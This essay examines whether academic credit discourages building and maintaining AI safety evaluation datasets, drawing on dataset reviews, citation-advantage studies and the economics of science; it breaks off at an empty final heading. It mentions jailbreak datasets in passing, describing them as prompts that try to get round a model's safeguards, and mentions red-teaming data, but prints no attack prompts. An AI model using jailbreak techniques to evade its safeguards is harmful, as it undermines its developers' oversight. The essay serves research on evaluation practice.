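# Incentives for building and maintaining AI safety evaluation datasets

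## Safety evaluation datasets and how academics earn credit

A safety evaluation dataset is a set of prompts, questions or tasks used to test whether an AI system behaves harmfully or has abilities that could help someone do harm. University researchers build many of the public ones, and companies, governments and non-profit groups build others. The results also matter outside research. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 110 critical studies, that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks partly to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

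Academics who build and maintain safety evaluation datasets earn academic credit as other scientists do, through publications and citations that count towards jobs, promotion and grants. Critics suspect that this system rewards the wrong work on datasets, and that publicly available safety tests are worse as a result. The suspicion is plausible, but testing it requires knowing what a dataset consists of, what labour goes into it and which parts of that labour earn credit.

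### From one item to a score

In an invented example, the prompt is "My bathroom tiles are filthy. Can I mix bleach with an ammonia cleaner to get something stronger?" A reply scores one point if it advises against mixing the two and explains that the mixture releases toxic gas, and zero otherwise.

A dataset of such items becomes a benchmark when its authors add a fixed metric (the formula that turns marks into a number) and a fixed procedure, so that anyone can compare systems under the same conditions. If a chatbot earns the point on 430 of a benchmark's 500 items, it scores 86%. If the authors then drop the demand for an explanation and accept any reply that advises against the dangerous act, and 40 more replies pass, the score rises to 94% even though the chatbot's replies haven't changed. In tests of dangerous abilities, such as questions about making pathogens more infectious, a high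 score is instead a bad sign.

*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways of defining a task. One describes the relation that should hold between input and output, such as "gives safe advice about household hazards". The other is a list of items with their correct answers. A chatbot can match the listed answers without satisfying the described relation. For example, one that gives the toxic-gas warning whenever the word "bleach" appears would pass the sample item, but would also give the warning to somebody asking how to get bleach out of a shirt. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is claimed to measure.

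### The labour behind a dataset

Building a safety evaluation dataset involves designing the test, collecting or writing the prompts, labelling the right answers, coding the software that runs the test and marks the replies, and documenting all of this for other users. Mistakes at any of these stages are hard to see in the final score. Paullada and colleagues recount an attempt to rebuild ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following its original procedure. The new version differed, largely because of how the builders combined the judgements of several labellers, and different thresholds for agreement produced very different datasets. Eriksson and colleagues cite a check of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks, which found that only four came with scripts for replicating the results. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024)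 cites a survey of more than 100 papers introducing computer-vision datasets, which found that 36.6% of the papers did not describe the labellers.

After release, a dataset needs maintenance, which means fixing errors, updating code, answering users and issuing new versions. Neglect causes problems even with very simple data. Longjohn and colleagues describe how several versions of Iris, a small table of flower measurements used by generations of students, circulated for years with different values, so published results on it are not necessarily comparable. Safety tests also become less useful over time. Test items leak into the training data of new models and inflate their scores (contamination), or the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them (saturation). At some point somebody should deprecate the benchmark by giving public notice that people should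 stop using all or part of it. Longjohn and colleagues found no standard process for this, and creators often withdraw a dataset without explaining why.

Dataset builders earn academic credit at one point in this sequence, when they write a data paper, a publication whose main contribution is the dataset and its description. They usually write it once the documentation is in reasonable shape, and maintenance and retirement come afterward.

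### Priority, speed and reputation

The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), described recognition by fellow scientists as the main reward in science. The economist Paul David, in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* (2003), explains why this reward depends on results. A university can check that a researcher turns up and teaches, and it pays a fixed salary for that. It cannot judge the search for discoveries by counting hours, so the variable part of the reward (standing, promotion, prizes, access to resources) depends on new output. In David's comparison, a mine pays the second miner about as much for a ton of coal as it paid the first, but a paper that exactly repeats an earlier one has no claim to an equal reward.

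Under the priority rule, whoever reports a finding first takes the credit. Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the rule spreads effort across competing research programmes in a way that benefits society. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) replies that this defence assumes findings will replicate, while the rule systematically discourages anyone from checking. Repairing a dataset resembles replication because it makes an existing contribution more dependable without adding a new one.

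Credit may also affect how much care authors take before they publish. The philosopher Remco Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, models a scientist who cares only about credit and must choose how sure to be of a result before submitting it. Call that confidence p. More confidence takes more time, so the number of studies the scientist finishes per year, λ(p), falls as p rises, and reaches zero at certainty. Reviewers accept a sound paper with probability β and mistakenly accept a flawed one with probability α. If a sound publication earns credit a and a flawed one earns credit e, the expected credit per year is

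C(p) = λ(p) × [β·a·p + α·e·(1 − p)]

The value to society has the same form, except that a flawed paper is worth less to society than to its author. Heesen proves that the author's best p is then never higher than society's best p, and is lower outside a few special cases. As a made-up example, suppose that Heesen's illustrative curve, λ(p) = 1 − p², applies, that reviewers accept every sound paper and half of the flawed ones, and that a flawed paper earns half the credit of a sound one but is worth nothing to society. The author does best by submitting at about 48% confidence, but submitting at about 58% would be best for society. There would be no gap if reviewers caught every flawed paper.

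The model contains no data and leaves out every motive except credit, but two of its features seem useful for thinking about datasets. First, Heesen counts a result as accurate if nobody ever tries to reproduce it, and many labels in a test set may never be rechecked. Second, the p that is best for society is well below 1, so errors in a dataset don't necessarily indicate bad incentives, since perfect labels would take too much work.

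An author's fame also affects how much credit they get. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States, who said repeatedly that eminent scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. He named this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have receive more. It appears mainly when scientists of unequal fame write a paper together or make the same discovery independently. The laureates were describing an advantage they enjoyed themselves, which makes their testimony more credible than complaints from unknown scientists would be, though Merton treats it only as presumptive evidence. He also saw some use in the effect, because a familiar name helps readers choose among more articles than they can read. According to a figure he cites, an individual chemist reads about half of one per cent of the articles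 in chemistry journals. The effect is harder to isolate with benchmarks, because a shared test becomes more useful as more people adopt it, whoever wrote it. How much an author's prominence adds to that would need to be measured.

### The low standing of data work

Interviews from 2020 suggest that dataset builders may face a further disadvantage within AI. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who were applying AI to problems such as cancer diagnosis, crop disease and lending. Of these, 23 worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", meaning a data problem that compounds and causes damage later, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project. In one case, a model trained on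 clean images to detect eye disease failed in use when small specks of dust got onto the images.

The interviewees said that work on models brought publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and went largely unrewarded. The paper's title quotes a practitioner working on healthcare in India.

People often quote the 92% figure without its context. It is the share of interviewees who reported problems with data, not the share whom the reward system discouraged from data work. The researchers recruited interviewees partly through professional networks and personal contacts, and only nine of the 53 worked in academia. The projects were applied ones that mostly used data to train and run their systems, so extending the finding to safety test sets is an inference. The interviews also predate the dedicated track for dataset papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning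 conference, opened in 2021. Later reviews still describe data work as undervalued, but Eriksson and colleagues cite these same interviews for the point, so the agreement among reviews is weaker support than it looks.

### Why nobody pays for the repair

Even if the field admired data work as much as model work, a problem of ownership would remain. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less of it for others and if keeping people from using it is difficult or costly. David applies the idea to scientific knowledge in general, and a dataset that anyone can download comes close to fitting it. Its many users can benefit without contributing, which is called free-riding. One weakness of open science, according to David, is that it systematically provides too little of the documentation and annotation that keep public databases accurate and up to date.

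Test sets fit the definition imperfectly. Unlike a theorem, a test set can become less useful with exposure, because every public copy raises the chance that its items end up in somebody's training data. Authors can guard against this by keeping the items private, but then outsiders cannot inspect them.

Suppose a benchmark's scoring script has a bug that its author could fix in 10 hours, saving each of 100 research groups 2 hours of working around it. The fix would save the field 190 hours net, but the author would lose 10 hours and gain no publication. The other groups have little reason to fix it either, since each would spend 10 hours to save 2. Some authors will fix the bug anyway, out of pride or because they use the benchmark themselves. Others may hope that a dependable resource will bring citations to the original paper, much as papers with shared data seem to collect more citations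 than similar papers without it, but that return is uncertain.

The calculation also assumes that users adopt the fix. In the German Credit data, a set of bank records used to test methods for predicting who will repay a loan, the documentation mixed up or misdescribed the categories of eight variables. Groemping found the papers describing the data's origins, worked out the correct codes and deposited a corrected version in 2019. Longjohn and colleagues report that the flawed 1994 original has nonetheless been widely used. If only 10 of the 100 groups in the invented example adopted the fix, the net gain would shrink from 190 hours to 10. A maintainer therefore has to reach users as well as correct the data, and this extra work also goes unrewarded.

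### Three charges

These arguments lead to three criticisms of academic credit, namely that it leaves AI safety with evaluation datasets that are too few, too narrow in range, and too poor in quality. Evidence that these shortfalls exist is much easier to find than evidence that academic credit causes them.

Scarcity is the hardest claim to establish, because the number of datasets is weak evidence of whether there are enough. David makes the same point about basic research, since some companies funding it does not show that they fund enough. Better evidence of scarcity would be a risk for which developers or regulators want a public test but cannot find one, or researchers who drop dataset projects because the work would not help their careers. Fast growth in new safety datasets under the existing rewards would be evidence against scarcity, at least if the new datasets test different things.

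If academic credit narrows coverage, we would expect many datasets on topics that are cheap to test and easy to publish, and little coverage of serious risks. Eriksson and colleagues collect complaints that fit this pattern, including that most benchmarks use text, that safety evaluations deal almost entirely with English, and that tests of corrigibility (whether a system accepts correction by its operators) are practically missing. But gaps can also arise because some risks are hard to define and because publishing the test questions for others would be dangerous. A government laboratory would face the same obstacles. If builders whose careers don't depend on citations leave the same gaps as academics, credit is probably not the main cause.

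The signs of poor quality are wrong labels, code that outsiders cannot rerun, weak construct validity and neglect after release. Credit is to blame for these defects only if careful work goes unrewarded. Authors have little to gain from extra care if well-made and well-maintained benchmarks attract no more users or citations than careless ones. But if users prefer the better benchmarks, credit already favours quality to some degree, and the remaining defects need another explanation, possibly a lack of money or training. Sambasivan and colleagues heard that university courses taught models and tools but rarely how to clean or collect data.

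The most persuasive evidence for all three charges would be that people changed what they build and maintain after the rewards changed, for example after they gained a new place to publish datasets or a salary for maintaining them. Comparisons between existing datasets are much easier to find, but other causes could more easily explain the differences.

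## Who builds safety datasets and what they cover

The number of public safety datasets grew quickly after 2022. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and 102 of them came out in 2023 or 2024. How much this growth weakens the claim that safety datasets are scarce depends on how much of the material was new and whether anyone uses it.

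### What counted as a safety dataset

The review included only datasets of text that could serve as a prompt, dealt explicitly with safety, and could be downloaded from GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites where researchers share code and data. The reviewers defined safety broadly, including datasets on social bias, toxic language, harmful advice, moral values, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards). They left out images, audio, tests for code-writing models, and general tests of knowledge or reasoning. Builders intended 112 of the 144 included datasets for evaluation alone and six specifically for training safer models.

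Keyword searches combining terms such as "language model", "safety" and "dataset" returned thousands of papers and still missed relevant ones that never mention safety. In January 2024 the reviewers instead published a list of 44 datasets they already knew on a website, SafetyPrompts.com, and advertised it on Twitter and Reddit. Other researchers and practitioners suggested another 51. The reviewers then checked the paper behind each of these 95 for references to further datasets, and did the same for every new find (a snowball search). This added 49 more by the cutoff on 17 December 2024.

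A search of this kind finds datasets that other researchers know about or cite. It could easily miss a Thai or Swahili dataset that nobody in the reviewers' network knew of. The review may therefore exaggerate how much English dominates and how concentrated dataset builders are in a few institutions.

### Growth and recycling

The review lists nine datasets up to the end of 2020, 16 from 2021, 17 from 2022, 43 from 2023 and 59 from 2024. The jump in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Of the 25 datasets from before 2022, 14 dealt with social bias, and nearly all of those covered gender bias. Companies helped widen the range of topics in 2022, when Anthropic released two broad collections of red-teaming data (records of deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and Meta published a general safety test. In 2024, 15 of the 59 new datasets each tested one specific concern,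 such as privacy.

Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. By this count, the number of datasets with entirely new material fell from 33 to 25, although the total number of datasets rose.

Röttger and colleagues see the reuse as a sign of a maturing field. That is reasonable where a new dataset brings older ones into a common format. *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* (Röttger, 2025), the website behind the review, lists one example, JBBBehaviours, which helps researchers compare jailbreaking methods and combines items from AdvBench and HarmBench with new handwritten ones. But reuse also makes the number of datasets a poor guide to the amount of distinct testing. If three benchmarks of 500 items each shared the same 400 items, they would contain 700 different items in total, not 1,500. Academic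 credit could encourage recycling, because researchers can publish a new paper on a rearranged dataset with less work than on an original one. The counts are consistent with that explanation, but they are equally consistent with researchers sensibly choosing to build on items that others have already tried out.

The comparison between 2023 and 2024 also depends on how the reviewers dated each dataset. Röttger dates JBBBehaviours to December 2024 but records adding it to the website on 1 August 2024. The dates therefore seem to be those of the conferences where the papers appeared, which can be months after the data went online. If the review's yearly totals use the same dates, some datasets counted in 2024 may have been available in 2023. Correcting the dates would probably not remove the large rise after 2022, but it might remove the smaller rise from 43 to 59 and the fall in original datasets.

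### The builders

University and non-profit researchers created 69 of the 144 datasets (47.9%) without company co-authors. Mixed teams from academia and industry created 45 (31.3%), and company employees alone created 30 (20.8%). Company employees therefore contributed to just over half of the datasets.

The 47.9% figure does not measure the share of datasets built for academic credit. The review groups universities with non-profit organisations, and one of the non-profits, the Allen Institute for AI, contributed to 15 datasets, as many as Stanford University. Its scientists publish at the same conferences as academics but do not come up for tenure. Researchers in companies can also gain reputation and job offers from papers. Academics on mixed teams presumably wanted publications as much as other academics did.

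A small group of institutions accounts for much of the work. The datasets' authors came from 156 institutions, of which 101 contributed to only one dataset. A dataset with authors from several institutions counts once for each. Stanford and the Allen Institute contributed to the most datasets, followed by the University of California, Berkeley (14), the University of Washington and Meta (13 each), and Carnegie Mellon University (12). Anthropic contributed to nine, Microsoft to seven and Google to six. Of the 20 most productive institutions, 16 are based in the United States. The exceptions are Bocconi University in Milan (11), the University of Oxford (five), and the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University in Beijing (four each). Bocconi may rank high partly because three of the four reviewers worked there and started their search from datasets they already knew.

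Most builders published their datasets in conference papers. Computational linguistics conferences published 68 of the datasets, and three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML) published 33. Another 11 appeared elsewhere, including two in journals. Of the rest, 28 existed only as preprints, some of which may still have been under review, and four only as blog posts. These figures suggest that academics get some reward for creating safety datasets, but a catalogue of published datasets omits projects that researchers abandoned or never started because the reward looked too small.

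### Languages and sources of prompts

Of the 144 datasets, 113 (78.5%) use only English and 10 use only Chinese. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one single-language dataset each, and the remaining 16 combine English with other languages. The broadest covers 106 languages, but its builders machine-translated the test cases from English. Researchers can use translated test cases to check whether a model refuses the same request in Hausa as in English, but those cases will not include the slurs, stereotypes or local scams that a Hausa speaker would have thought of.

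Few of the datasets record how people actually talk to chatbots. About half (70) are handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them. Another 26 rely on templates. HolisticBias, for instance, combines 26 sentence patterns with around 600 terms describing people to generate about 460,000 test cases. Language models, most often some version of GPT-3.5, wrote all the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets from 2023 and 2024.

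Real messages are messier than the ones researchers invent. A researcher testing advice on household chemicals might write "Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia?", while a frightened user might type "used 2 cleaners in the bath now my eyes sting". A model could answer the first correctly and miss the danger in the second. The review counts 13 jailbreak datasets since August 2023, but these don't fill the gap. Röttger and colleagues point out that jailbreak prompts may resemble what sophisticated attackers write, but don't capture the risks to vulnerable people who mean no harm.

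The datasets also vary in size. The smallest has 40 author-written prompts for testing whether models would produce hate speech. The largest has 21.5 million multiple-choice questions, which a program generated from individual answers to an international survey of values. Each counts as one dataset in the totals.

### What companies used in 2024

To see which datasets developers used, the reviewers took the top 50 entries on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, as of 25 July 2024. These came from 29 model releases, all by companies. The reviewers read the technical reports, blog posts and model cards (developers' summaries of a model's properties) for each release. Sixteen releases reported at least some numerical safety results, and the other 13 reported none. The 29 releases used only 14 open safety datasets, six of which were used in just one release.

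TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, appeared in eight releases. Developers often presented it as a test of ability rather than safety. BBQ, which tests for social bias in question answering, appeared in six. No other dataset appeared in more than three. The five most popular datasets all date from 2020 or 2022. Two of them, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, ask a model to complete a fragment of text, which is not how most people use a chatbot.

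The review dates 85 datasets to 2023 or earlier, and 14 is less than a sixth of that number. Comparing these 14 datasets with all 144 would be unfair, because the 144 include datasets from the second half of 2024, after the reviewers had drawn their sample of models.

Companies may have done more testing than their limited use of public datasets suggests. Of the 16 releases with safety results, 11 used undisclosed company data, and three of those, Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2 and Microsoft's Phi 3, reported results on nothing else. The reviewers could also count only what developers published at release, so they could not distinguish a company that tested a model thoroughly but kept the results private from one that did no testing.

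Builders of general benchmark collections had not settled on a common set of safety datasets either. The reviewers examined nine popular collections, three of them specifically about safety. The nine included 26 open safety datasets, and 17 of those appeared in only one collection. None of the nine covered the whole range of risks. TrustLLM, the broadest, tested for bias and compliance with malicious instructions but not for sycophancy or knowledge of chemical weapons.

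These figures describe mid-2024, and developers have since replaced the models in the sample. Later evidence on use is more limited but consistent with them. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of benchmarking under the European Union's AI Act, examined public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. Tests of general knowledge, reasoning and common sense were widely used, while BBQ and TruthfulQA were less common.

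Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people between November 2025 and January 2026 who had developed safety benchmarks, and reported the results in *Between Rigor and Reality*. Those working in industry said they did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations, relying instead on red-teaming, logs of user conversations and user feedback. Participants were often unsure whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but did not know whether other developers had adopted it.

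Five interviewees, recruited through professional networks and social media, cannot show how common these practices are. But their accounts suggest that companies might prefer internal data partly because user logs contain the natural conversations that most public datasets lack.

### Newer counts, languages and countries

Röttger and colleagues expected even more new datasets in 2025 than in 2024, but it is not clear that this happened. Their website listed 149 datasets as of 4 April 2025, only five more than their review, though the small increase probably reflects how often one researcher can update a list more than how many datasets came out.

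*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) is a larger catalogue, covering 195 safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026. The number of new benchmarks peaks at 57 in 2023, falls by 18% in 2024 and drops more steeply in 2025, which Solanke interprets as the start of a shift from rapid expansion to consolidation. The 2024 decline conflicts with the rise from 43 to 59 in the earlier review. Different inclusion rules could explain this, as could different dating, if Solanke counted a benchmark from its preprint and the earlier reviewers from its conference. The 2025 drop is especially uncertain because recent benchmarks have had less time to collect citations and are harder to find, so an incomplete catalogue will tend to show a decline in its latest years even if output is steady.

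Other reviews also find many safety datasets but do not establish a trend. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 benchmarks, defining safety broadly as any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They classified 170 of the benchmarks as tests of risks known in advance. The counts of 144, 195 and 210 do not show growth over time, because the three collections follow different rules and presumably overlap.

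Some of the new work also goes beyond chat prompts. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026 that test agents, which are systems that use tools, run code or act in a digital environment. These benchmarks may need a simulated inbox or a working website as well as a list of questions. A catalogue of text prompts will omit much of this work, and more of it as companies deploy more agents.

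Work in languages other than English also increased noticeably from late 2023, according to *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 43 papers from June 2021 to June 2025. The datasets in these papers cover 111 languages, but very unevenly. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear in one each. Almost 90% of the datasets include at least one language from the group with the richest digital resources, and only 7.7% include a language with virtually none. Many builders just machine-translated existing benchmarks. In Solanke's catalogue, 165 of the 195 benchmarks (85%) are only in English.

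The best recent figures on which countries produce benchmarks cover all benchmarks, not only safety ones. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) estimate that the United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of the language-model benchmarks in a public registry as of June 2025. Google, Microsoft and Stanford were the best-connected institutions in their network of benchmarks and authors. Of the 134 benchmarks that met their openness criteria, 13 explicitly targeted fairness or bias and four targeted toxicity.

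The national shares are rough because the researchers had a language model name each author's institution and country from only the paper's title and year, and they did not reconcile different names for the same institution. BIG-bench, a very large project, also connects to 18.8% of all the benchmarks, authors and institutions in the network, which may inflate the prominence of the institutions the model assigned to its many authors. China is more prominent here than in the safety review, where only two of the 20 most productive institutions were in mainland China or Hong Kong. The difference could reflect a real change since 2024, the wider range of subjects, or the guessed affiliations.

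The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives indirect evidence about where the capacity to build safety tests is lacking. It assesses 24 countries, partly on whether they have built and maintained safety benchmarks and datasets and whether institutions abroad use them. Technical safety and evaluation is among the weaker areas overall, and is weaker still in the lowest-income group (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). But that area also includes safety research, red-teaming and deployment controls, so a low rating need not mean a lack of datasets.

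### Shortages of particular kinds

Researchers have produced far more safety datasets than developers report using, even if the number of new ones stopped rising in 2024. This evidence does not fit the claim that there are too few overall. Solanke argues that the main problem is fragmentation rather than scarcity, partly because benchmarks give the same name to different measurements. For example, one benchmark's "safety score" measures whether a model strictly avoids leaking forbidden information, while another's is a weighted measure of medical safety. A developer comparing models on one of these risks learns little from the test for the other.

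Low use does not prove a surplus, though. Companies may ignore public datasets because they have better private ones, because the public ones test the wrong things, or because nobody requires them to report the results. If the public ones test the wrong things, there can be many datasets and still a shortage of suitable ones. The most plausible shortages are of tests based on ordinary conversations and tests that native speakers write in languages with few digital resources.

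Conversational tests are scarce even though raw material for them exists, at least in English. Röttger and colleagues point to WildChat and LMSYS, two public collections of real conversations with chatbots, as possible sources. Somebody would still have to select the conversations that involve a risk and decide what a safe reply to each would be. The second step can be slow even for experts. Li and colleagues interviewed a developer working on mental health who described repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling, because clinical psychiatrists disagreed about what counted as harm.

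The reviews count existing datasets and, in some cases, the datasets developers use. They do not measure unmet demand, which would be more direct evidence of a shortage.

These figures also don't show what share of all safety evaluation academics provide. The 47.9% covers only open text datasets up to 2024, which leaves out private datasets and tests of images, audio and code. If companies held another 56 text datasets privately, bringing the total to 200, the share from academic and non-profit teams would fall from 47.9% to 34.5%, and the share from company teams would rise from 20.8% to 43%. The real number of private datasets is unknown, and a count would still give a 40-prompt test the same weight as one that took a year to build.

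Anyone can use the review's public data to partly check whether academic credit causes the shortages. The data record each dataset's language, method of creation and type of author, so the gaps left by company and university teams can be compared. Even if university teams had published markedly fewer non-English and conversational datasets, companies' larger budgets and access to user conversations could explain the difference.

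## How many extra citations shared data brings

Papers that share their data tend to collect more citations than similar papers that don't. If sharing causes the difference, researchers already get some academic credit for preparing data that others can use. Estimates of the difference range from about 4% to 69%. Most come from medicine, biology and astronomy, and none concerns AI safety.

### From raw counts to an estimate

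Comparing the average citation counts of papers with and without shared data can badly mislead. *Sharing Detailed Research Data Is Associated with Increased Citation Rate* (Piwowar, Day and Fridsma, 2007) examined 85 cancer trials that used microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. The 41 trials with public data averaged about 130 citations over 2004 and 2005, and the other 44 averaged about 21. But all 12 trials in the most prominent journals had shared their data, and those papers would probably have attracted many citations anyway.

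The bias can also make sharing appear to reduce citations. In *Open Science in Astrophysics*, Joshi and Croft (2026) found that papers with public code had a median of three citations, compared with five for those without. The papers with code were newer, so they had less time to collect citations.

Researchers therefore use regression, which estimates how citations vary with data sharing among papers that are alike in other measured respects. A typical model is

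log(citations + 1) = a + b × shared + c₁ × age + c₂ × log(authors) + c₃ × journal + c₄ × field

where "shared" is 1 if the data are public and 0 if not. The logarithm stops a few very highly cited papers from dominating the result, and adding 1 lets the model include papers with no citations. The fitted value of b gives the advantage, which is e^b − 1. If b is 0.042, for example, papers with shared data have about 4.3% more citations than otherwise similar papers. (Strictly, the percentage applies to citations plus one, which matters only for papers with few citations.) In the cancer trials, an advantage of 69% remained after the researchers took logarithms and controlled for publication date, the journal's impact factor and whether any author worked in the United States.

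### What the controls leave out

A regression can adjust only for things that somebody has measured. In an invented example, careful teams write 100 papers that get 60 citations each, and share the data for 60 of them. Less careful teams write another 100 papers that get 30 citations each, and share the data for 20. Sharing has no effect on citations here, yet the papers with shared data average 52.5 citations and the others 40, an apparent advantage of 31%. Controlling for care would remove this advantage, but no database records how careful a team was.

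Funding could have the same effect. Joshi and Croft found that papers acknowledging five or more grants shared data and code about twice as often as papers acknowledging none. Controlling for the number of grants changed their estimates by less than 10%, which is somewhat reassuring, but they counted a large NASA grant the same as a small travel award.

*Data reuse and the open data citation advantage* (Piwowar and Vision, 2013) includes a reanalysis that shows how much missing controls can change the estimate. With the three controls from the 2007 study, 308 cancer papers from the early 2000s showed a citation advantage of 47% for shared data. Adding controls for the number of authors and the last author's citation record reduced the estimate to 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 17% loss to a 66% gain.

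### Larger samples, mostly smaller estimates

Piwowar and Vision's main analysis covered 10,555 gene-expression papers and controlled for factors including the journal, date, subject and authors' publication histories. Papers with public data had 9% more citations (95% confidence interval 5% to 13%). The advantage was about 30% for papers from 2004 and 2005 and smaller for the newest papers, perhaps because other researchers hadn't yet had time to use the data.

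Colavizza, Hrynaszkiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *The citation advantage of linking publications to research data*, collected 531,889 articles from two open-access publishers, PLOS and BMC. They trained a classifier to sort the articles' statements about where readers could find the data. Articles that linked to a repository had up to 25.36% more citations after three years. The regression used only the 367,836 articles old enough to have three years of citations, and the words "up to" are important. By the conversion given above, its coefficients imply an advantage of about 29% for BMC articles but only 9% for PLOS articles. (The published 25.36% comes from a slightly different calculation.)

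That gap between publishers helps explain a much lower figure from some of the same researchers. *An Analysis of the Effects of Sharing Research Data, Code, and Preprints* (Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2024) examined 121,999 papers, more than four-fifths of them from PLOS. Putting data in a repository was associated with 4.3% more citations, while sharing code brought no significant gain. PLOS requires authors to share their data in some form, so many papers in the comparison group had also shared theirs, often as supplementary files. The 4.3% therefore partly measures the advantage of a repository over less convenient ways of sharing. PLOS, which promotes data sharing, funded the study and employed three of its authors, so its interests are unlikely to explain the low estimate.

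Colavizza, Cadwallader and Hrynaszkiewicz (2026, first released in 2025) found higher figures in the French government's database of publications by researchers in France. Their paper, *An Analysis of the Effects of Open Science Indicators on Citations*, reports 14.3% more citations for papers with shared data and 13.5% more for those with shared software. Unlike the two earlier studies, it could not control for the authors' reputation. When the researchers ran the model on the roughly 2,800 papers in both the French and PLOS collections, the advantage for data was still about 16%. Differences between the papers therefore can't fully explain why the estimate is so much higher than 4.3%. The missing control and a broader definition of sharing probably contribute.

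Joshi and Croft's estimates for astrophysics are higher again, at 32% more citations for papers that share data and 16% more for those that share code. Only 1,101 of the 53,194 papers in their sample counted as sharing data, because they looked only for links to Zenodo, a general-purpose repository. Many astronomers deposit data in specialised archives instead, so the comparison group includes papers that shared data elsewhere. The model did not control for the journal, which the researchers consider the most likely remaining source of bias.

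| Study | Papers in the regression | Control for authors' past record | Control for journal | Extra citations for shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piwowar and colleagues, 2007 | 85 | No | Impact factor | 69% |
| Piwowar and Vision, 2013 | 10,555 | Yes | Journal and impact factor | 9% |
| Colavizza and colleagues, 2020 | 367,836 | Yes | Publisher and field | Up to 25% |
| Colavizza and colleagues, 2024 | 121,999 | Yes | PLOS, PLOS ONE or other | 4.3% |
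| Colavizza and colleagues, 2026 | 337,928 | No | None | 14.3% |
| Joshi and Croft, 2026 | 53,194 | No | None | 32% |

The three studies that controlled for the authors' past record found advantages of 4.3%, 9% and up to 25%, while the three that did not found 14.3%, 32% and 69%. The ranges overlap, and the studies differ in many other ways. Still, this pattern and the reanalysis of the 308 cancer papers together suggest that the authors' standing accounts for part of the larger figures.

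The advantage also varies by discipline. In the French data it was 34.9% in medical research, 6.5% in computer science and slightly negative in the humanities. The same model associates open access with 17.8% fewer citations in computer science. Free access seems unlikely to reduce citations, so this estimate probably reflects other differences between papers. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Does interdisciplinary breadth shape research data sharing and citation impact?*, found the largest advantage in history and a negative but uncertain one in digital humanities. They sampled 566,188 articles, taking up to 20,000 of the most cited per field and year, so their results may not hold for less-cited papers.

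### When journals require sharing

Changes in journal policy help separate the effect of sharing data from the effect of having a careful team, because once a journal requires public data, even authors who would rather not share are supposed to do so. *A study of the impact of data sharing on article citations* (Christensen, Dafoe and colleagues, 2019) compared empirical articles published shortly before and after 17 leading journals introduced such a rule. Over the first five years, articles published after the change received 0.20 fewer citations a year (standard error 0.42), which is not a significant difference.

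This is weaker evidence against an advantage than it looks, because many authors ignored the rules. After the change, the proportion of articles with public data ranged from 0% to 83% across journals and averaged 35%. If sharing raises citations by 9% and the rules led an extra 35% of authors to share, average citations would rise by only about 3%. The articles received about four citations each in their first year, so the rise would be roughly 0.13 of a citation per article, far too small for the study to detect.

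Christensen and colleagues then examined two journals that enforced their data-sharing policies more strictly, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Journal of Political Science*. Data were available for less than a quarter of articles before the new policies and for about 70% immediately afterwards. The researchers used the policies as an instrument: they predicted from the journal and publication date how likely each article was to have public data, then estimated how citations varied with that prediction instead of with the authors' own choices. Sharing appeared to bring 97 extra citations per article (standard error 34), nearly doubling the average of 99. The gain showed up only in total citations by 2017, not in citations from the articles' first five years.

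The method works only if the policies affected citations solely through data sharing. At the *American Economic Review*, the mix of articles changed at about the same time as the policy. Experimental studies became more common, and the share of articles from the most prestigious institutions rose by as much as 24 percentage points relative to a comparison journal. One estimate for economics alone is 673 extra citations, compared with an average of 123, which is too large to be believable. The researchers found no such shifts at the political science journal, but their main estimate combines the two journals.

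Other evidence from policy changes is just as unsettled. *The academic impact of Open Science* (Klebel, Traag and colleagues, 2025), a review that found 22 studies of open data and citations, describes two studies of the same journal's sharing policy. One reported that citations increased by 1.5 to 2 times and the other by 1 to 4 times. The review also describes research in which papers with public data gained citations at first but later fell behind, apparently because competitors used the data and drew citations away from the original paper. The reviewers still find some positive effect convincing, mainly because of Piwowar and Vision's study. That seems reasonable, but the size of the causal effect remains unknown.

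### A paper with 40 citations

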